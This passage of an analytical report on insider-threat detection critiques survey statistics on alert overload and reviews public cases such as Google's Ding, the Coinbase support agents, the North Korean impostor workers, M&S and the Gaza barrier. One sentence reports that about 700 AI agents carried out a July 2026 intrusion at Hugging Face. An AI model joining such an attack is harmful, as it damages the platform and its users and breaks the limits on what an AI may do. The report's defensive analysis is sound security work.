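- It writes that 74% of organisations rank negligent insiders as their "top concern", ahead of compromised accounts (65%) and malicious insiders (59%). These add up to 198%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one.
- It writes that a third of organisations use five or more insider-risk tools, "yet" 66% struggle with detection accuracy. This would be an argument for buying one integrated product if the organisations with many tools struggled as much as the others, but the announcement doesn't compare them.

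Comparisons within the survey are more useful than the 90% figure, because the same people answered in the same circumstances. 57% reported success in using AI to triage alerts and score risks, but only 26% reported success in using it to automate incident response. A difference this large suggests that organisations find automated response harder, although respondents may have counted a shorter queue alone as success.

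Negligence was reported more often than malice in both surveys. In Deloitte's, about 71% of organisations had recorded negligent incidents and 41% malicious ones. Unlike careless employees, thieves try to hide what they have done, so some of the difference may come from malicious incidents that nobody discovered.

### How many alerts go unread

Surveys about workload agree more closely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites the 2025 SOC survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of teams could not keep up with their alerts. In the much smaller survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 respondents found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not.

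Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security professionals in February 2026. Respondents said their organisations received almost 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unaddressed, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article about AI agents that investigate alerts. Antipov points out that the figures come from respondents' answers rather than system logs, and that Vectra has a commercial interest.

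The word "unaddressed" is also ambiguous. If software closes 1,800 of 3,000 alerts as duplicates and analysts read the rest, one respondent might answer that 60% go unaddressed and another that none do. The other 37% can't usually all be fully investigated either, because that would be about 1,100 alerts a day, which at ten minutes each would take 23 analysts a full working day. Most of these alerts probably get a quick look or an automatic response.

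Respondents can answer more reliably about their own working week. In the same survey, 71% said they put off important tasks at least two days a week to deal with alerts. Vectra's interest is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the SANS result makes the general complaint credible.

A vendor that asks the same questions every year can also show whether opinions are changing, if it recruits similar people each time. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* covers an earlier Vectra survey in which respondents blamed their vendors for too many false alarms. A Vectra vice president said the results had hardly changed from the year before.

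Heavy workloads can lead to missed attacks. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the most severe ones or relying too much on the tool's severity ratings. Analysts might then miss a low-severity alert about an accountant's unusual downloads, even though the detector had worked.

### Staff estimates and measured counts

These opinions can be compared with measurements from one SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from four years of its logs, or about 79,000 a day. According to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the daily alerts were linked to true attacks. That is roughly 8 a day, compared with 790 if 99% of alerts were false positives.

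The lead analyst may not have been wrong by a factor of 100, because he or she was describing alarms at another centre, and SOCs often combine many raw alerts into one alarm before an analyst sees it. The other 99.99% of alerts in the measured data included both failed attack attempts and benign triggers, which Yang and colleagues distinguish. Real attacks make up a tiny share of alerts in both staff accounts and measured data, but an analyst's estimate is too rough to use as the base rate for calculating a tool's precision.

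Staff have even less evidence when they estimate how many attacks their tools miss. Alahmadi and colleagues asked 20 respondents whether their tools frequently failed to detect security events. Five agreed, six disagreed and nine chose the neutral answer. The six who disagreed may have had tools that rarely missed attacks, or they may not have known about the attacks their tools missed.

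## Cases of insiders and outsiders that automated controls missed

Security staff can't count the attacks that their tools missed, but a few of these attacks become public when prosecutors bring charges, criminals demand money or a company's services stop working. Court papers, company filings and official inquiries then reveal part of what happened. Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

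1. What did the person do?
2. What control was in place?
3. Was the control learned, rule-based or human?
4. What finally exposed the act?
5. What do the sources leave unsaid?

### An engineer who copied Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over almost a year. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, and his job gave him permission to read them. Around June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors later raised the total to more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who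 Is Linwei Ding?*

Google restricted the files to staff who needed them and logged transfers to outside storage. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked login and building-entry records. One rule alerted the security team if an employee logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Prosecutors did not say whether any of the tools used machine learning. They also had a legal reason to describe the controls favourably, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

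| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins copying files to a personal account |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his company to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to another personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about the December uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
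| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, searches his network history and finds the first series |

Google detected the December uploads within six days but took 19 months to discover the first series. Investigators found those uploads by searching records that had existed all along. Either the tools gave the activity a low score, or they raised an alert that nobody followed up.

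Five hundred files over 346 days is about ten a week, and 1,000 would be about twenty. Neither rate seems unusual for an engineer whose job involves reading such documents. However, the indictment describes the uploads as periodic, so some daily totals may have been much higher. Nobody has published the daily figures or the scores that Google's tools gave them.

A human investigator also missed a chance to find the earlier uploads. On 8 December, Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently did not find the earlier uploads until it searched his history three weeks later. NDTV Profit reports that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left.

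Investigators then watched video from the building's entrance and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge while he was in China. Badge records and logins show where a badge was scanned or which account was used, but they don't identify the person, so the rule that compared them could not detect that someone else had Ding's badge.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the others stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five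 Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The judge overturned the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not proved during an 11-day trial that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. A tool that only records file transfers is therefore unlikely to identify a motive. But a security team needs only enough evidence to look at the rest of an employee's uploads, not proof of motive.

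### Support agents who sold Coinbase customers' data

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, used outside companies for some of its customer support. Criminals paid some of the support agents to pass on customers' names, addresses, identity documents and account details. The criminals used this information to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, according to Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*.

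Coinbase (2025) told investors that its security monitoring had caught agents opening data "without business need" in the months before the company received an email demanding money on 11 May 2025. It had fired the agents and warned customers whose information they might have seen. After the email, it concluded that the separate cases were part of one campaign, and it estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

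The monitoring therefore worked on at least some individual agents, but Coinbase didn't connect the cases until a criminal contacted it. A simple count might have helped. Suppose a support centre normally has one confirmed case of improper access a month, and that cases are independent of each other. The chance of five or more in a month is

$$1-e^{-1}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{1}{k!}\approx 0.004$$

Five cases in a month would be a good reason to look for a common cause, even if each agent had taken little. Coinbase did not say in its filing how many cases it had found or whether several came from the same centre.

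Coinbase also didn't explain in its filing how its monitoring worked. A tool that flags departures from an employee's usual behaviour would have difficulty detecting misuse by a support agent, whose job involves opening many customers' accounts. A rule could check whether each opened account matched a customer's request for help. That would fit the filing's phrase "without business need", but Coinbase didn't mention such a rule.

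#### A worker caught with a phone

Former employees of TaskUs, one of the outside companies, gave Reuters a different account of how part of the theft was discovered. They said someone caught a colleague in Indore, India, photographing her work screen with her own phone (Claims Journal, 2025). An access log can record that she opened an account, but not that she photographed it. Coinbase's statement about its monitoring may refer to other agents, so its software did not necessarily detect her.

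The sources also disagree about the scale and timing:

- A lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that the thefts began in September 2024 and that even team leaders took part. Coinbase had given late December as the start.
- Reuters' sources said that TaskUs told Coinbase about the Indore case in January 2025. In its statement to Reuters, Coinbase described the incident as recently discovered.
- TaskUs laid off 226 people at Indore in January, Fortune (2025) reports. The company says it found only two employees who stole data.

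The lawsuit's figures also need some caution. According to Weiss, it alleges that agents received $200 per picture and that one sometimes took as many as 200 pictures a day, which would come to $40,000 a day, an implausibly large bribe for a customer-service worker. No court has tested these claims, and TaskUs calls them entirely without merit. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

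### Employees who were never who they claimed to be

Ding and the support agents began as genuine employees, so security tools could have learned a baseline from their honest behaviour. North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities have no honest period from which to learn one. They earn money for their government, and some also steal data. Microsoft (2026) describes them answering public job adverts, attending interviews and setting up payroll accounts like any other new employee.

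A behaviour analytics tool then learns the impostor's habits as the employee's own. In the university design described earlier, an impostor who keeps to his own routine would score 0, while signing in by the person whose name he stole would trigger an alert. Comparing him with colleagues could help only if he works differently from them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 US companies from about 2021 to October 2024. The organisers used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Helpers in the United States kept the employers' laptops in their homes and let the workers use them from abroad. One worker had access to controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor for about ten weeks. Two organisers received prison sentences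 of 108 and 92 months.

Employers' human controls also failed. In another case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Americans who lent their identities to overseas workers helped them pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. A background check can confirm that a name belongs to a real person with a clean record without establishing who will do the work.

Federal investigators exposed these schemes, but they didn't explain in their announcements what first made them suspicious or whether any employer's software had raised an alert. The impostors' pay is a rough clue to how long they kept their jobs. In a third case, workers at 64 companies earned nearly $950,000 in total, according to CyberScoop. That is less than $15,000 per company, perhaps two months' pay for an American developer. Many may have lost their jobs quickly because someone became suspicious or their work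 was poor. In the scheme with more than 100 employers, the average was nearer $50,000 per company.

### Two impostors whom software helped to expose

KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired a fake IT worker from North Korea as a software engineer in 2024. He had used a stolen identity and an altered photograph to pass four video interviews and a background check. The company's endpoint software detected suspicious activity on his new laptop at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July (Sjouwerman, 2024, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*).

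The security team asked him about it, and he said he was trying to fix a slow internet connection. He said he couldn't take a call, then stopped answering. At about 10:20 p.m. the team cut the laptop off from the network. The response took 25 minutes, and KnowBe4 reports that it lost no data. New employees there start with restricted access, which might have limited the harm even if the response had been slower.

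The software detected malware, but it didn't detect the worker's false identity. Sjouwerman notes that impostors like this one usually do the job they are paid for. If this one had only written code, the software might have had nothing to flag. Sjouwerman doesn't say whether the software matched known malware, applied a rule or used a model that had learned from data. The case is good evidence that automated detection can catch an impostor who does something conspicuous, but it doesn't show that comparing behaviour with a baseline can identify one who avoids doing so.

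Amazon's case depended on a weaker signal. A staffing agency had supplied an administrator who supposedly worked in Arizona. According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, security software raised an alarm because his keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen. Amazon watched his work for several days, examined his job application and then dismissed him.

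A slow connection is normally poor evidence of fraud, because impostors are so rare that honest workers would cause nearly all the alerts. In this case, the impostor's job application also contained patterns that Amazon had seen before, which made the delay stronger evidence. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found the impostor if it had not been looking for North Korean workers. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to search for a particular kind of attack and explain why a feature should reveal it.

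Amazon also uses an AI model to screen applicants, and people check its findings. Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* reports that the company has blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans since April 2024. That figure doesn't show how many honest applicants Amazon rejected by mistake or how many impostors got through. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had found no impostors among its direct employees, but that could also be true if the screening had missed a few careful ones.

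### The impostor at Marks and Spencer

An outsider can also obtain a genuine account without getting a job. The British retailer Marks and Spencer suffered a ransomware attack in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person whose details they knew, and that a third party was involved.

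The first control to fail was therefore human, because somebody had to decide whether the impostor was genuine. Technical monitoring should then have had a chance to catch the attackers. But the first login after such a request is hard to judge, because an employee who has just replaced a lost phone also signs in with new credentials on a new device.

Shoppers had trouble with contactless payments and online orders for collection over the Easter weekend, and M&S disclosed the attack on 22 April. M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. It is unclear from public accounts what the company's detectors recorded between 17 April and the disruption. The delay could mean that no tool raised an alert, or that people misjudged an alert or responded too late.

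### Sensors and observers at the Gaza barrier

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through Israel's barrier around Gaza in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostage. The barrier had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns, and the attackers disabled much of the surveillance equipment early in the assault.

People interpreted most of what the equipment recorded. Soldiers called observers, most of them young women, watched the camera feeds from bases near the border. Surviving observers have said that they reported unusual training and other preparations for months, but their superiors did not act. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred from a large war and had relied too heavily on the barrier. The night before the attack, officers discussed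 signs of unusual activity but did not expect an imminent invasion.

The sensors had supplied useful information, so more sensitive equipment probably would not have changed the commanders' decision. In signal detection terms, the observers noticed a change, but their superiors demanded more evidence before treating it as preparation for an invasion. Repeated exercises may also have made such activity seem normal, much as slowly increasing downloads can raise an employee's baseline.

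Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because an inquiry starts with the reports that came true and works backwards. To judge whether commanders should have acted, investigators would also need to know how many similar reports had come to nothing, and the public accounts do not give that number. Nor do the accounts describe a learned classifier that scored the activity as harmless, so the case provides evidence about sensors and human judgement but little about machine learning.

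AI agents, rather than an employee or a human impostor, carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A baseline of staff habits is a poor guide to how hundreds of agents will behave.

### What the human cases have in common

| Case | How the person got in | What people did | What exposed it |
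|---|---|---|---|
| Google | His own job | An investigator heard his explanation, and the search of his history came three weeks later | News of his investor presentation |
| Coinbase | The agents' own jobs | Agents accepted bribes | Monitoring and a witness exposed individuals; an extortion email exposed the campaign |
| North Korean workers | Jobs under false identities | Recruiters accepted the identities, and paid helpers kept the laptops | Federal investigations |
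| M&S | Impersonation | Somebody believed the impostor | Unclear; customers noticed the disruption |
| Gaza barrier | Force | Commanders discounted warnings | The attack itself |

In four of the five cases, the person had valid access or persuaded somebody to provide it. A control that only checks whether an account has permission would have approved most of what followed. The Gaza attackers had no such access, and their preparations raised suspicion among the people watching them. Their case resembles the others mainly because somebody in authority believed an innocent interpretation.

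Single steps also looked ordinary. Engineers open design documents, support agents view customers' accounts, and new employees ask for a laptop at an unfamiliar address. A combination of steps is more informative. Suppose five kinds of activity each occur in 10% of employees' working weeks. If they were independent, all five would occur in the same week with probability

$$0.1^5=0.00001$$

A company with 10,000 employees has about 500,000 employee-weeks a year, so it would get only about five such combinations by chance if the activities were independent. In practice they are related, because an employee about to leave may copy personal files, travel and contact other companies, all for innocent reasons. The company would therefore get many more than five false alarms, though still far fewer than if it investigated each activity separately.

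Some of the most useful facts came from outside the logs. Google learned about Ding's company from a presentation in Beijing, and Coinbase learned about the campaign from an extortionist. Similarly, the managers Kennedy interviewed expected colleagues to notice insiders before the security team did. A tool could combine such information with its own alerts, but only if someone reported it first.

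The risk that someone will be persuaded to make an exception is harder to remove through automation, because companies need staff who can restore access for a colleague with a lost phone or accept a good reason for an odd file transfer. Without exceptions, honest employees would lose hours of work whenever a rule was wrong. KnowBe4's team handled this well because they listened to the new employee's explanation but isolated his laptop when they couldn't confirm it. Isolating a laptop for an evening is easy to reverse, so it is a better first response than dismissing someone or taking their word.

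### Why public cases can't give a detection rate

Every case in the table involved a large loss, a prosecution or a national inquiry, and the controls look worse as a result. Let m be the share of attacks that a company's controls miss. If a missed attack becomes public with probability a and a caught one with probability b, the share of public cases in which the controls failed is

$$\frac{ma}{ma+(1-m)b}$$

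Suppose the controls catch 90% of attacks. If 40% of missed attacks become public but only 1% of caught ones do, 82% of the public cases will be failures. A reader of the news would conclude that the controls hardly ever work.

US rules require listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, so insider cases are more likely to become public when controls fail to stop them early. Coinbase had dismissed support agents for improper access months before its filing, but told investors about this only after it had connected them with a campaign that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If its monitoring had stopped the first agent before he sold anything, Coinbase would probably not have made the filing.

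The selection of cases can also make controls look better than they are. An employee who steals files and is never discovered appears in no court record. Ding's first series of uploads might have remained unknown if he had not presented his company to investors, or if Google had not heard about it. Companies also choose which successes to publicise. Sjouwerman's account of the fake employee also advertises the security training that KnowBe4 sells. Amazon chose to tell journalists about the impostor it caught, and companies have less reason to disclose the ones they missed.

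Even detailed public documents rarely reveal where detection failed. There are several possibilities, and each calls for a different remedy:

- The system recorded nothing useful, as with the photographs in Indore. The company then needs another source of information or must restrict what an agent can see.
- It recorded the activity but gave it a low score. A better model or different features might help.
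- It raised an alert, and a person dismissed it. The company may need fewer false alarms, more staff or better information for them.

In Ding's case, Google later found the early uploads in its own history, which rules out the first explanation for them. The records don't distinguish between the other two. At M&S, all three are possible. Without the scores and thresholds, it is also impossible to tell whether distribution shift caused a miss or whether the tool would have missed the same conduct when newly trained.

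Companies could provide better evidence by recording the same four facts for every confirmed case, including small ones they never make public: when the activity first appeared in the logs, how the tool scored it, what threshold applied, and who or what noticed it. An industry body could then publish the totals without names. The totals would still omit undiscovered thefts, but would include both the agent caught on the first day and the engineer caught after 19 months.
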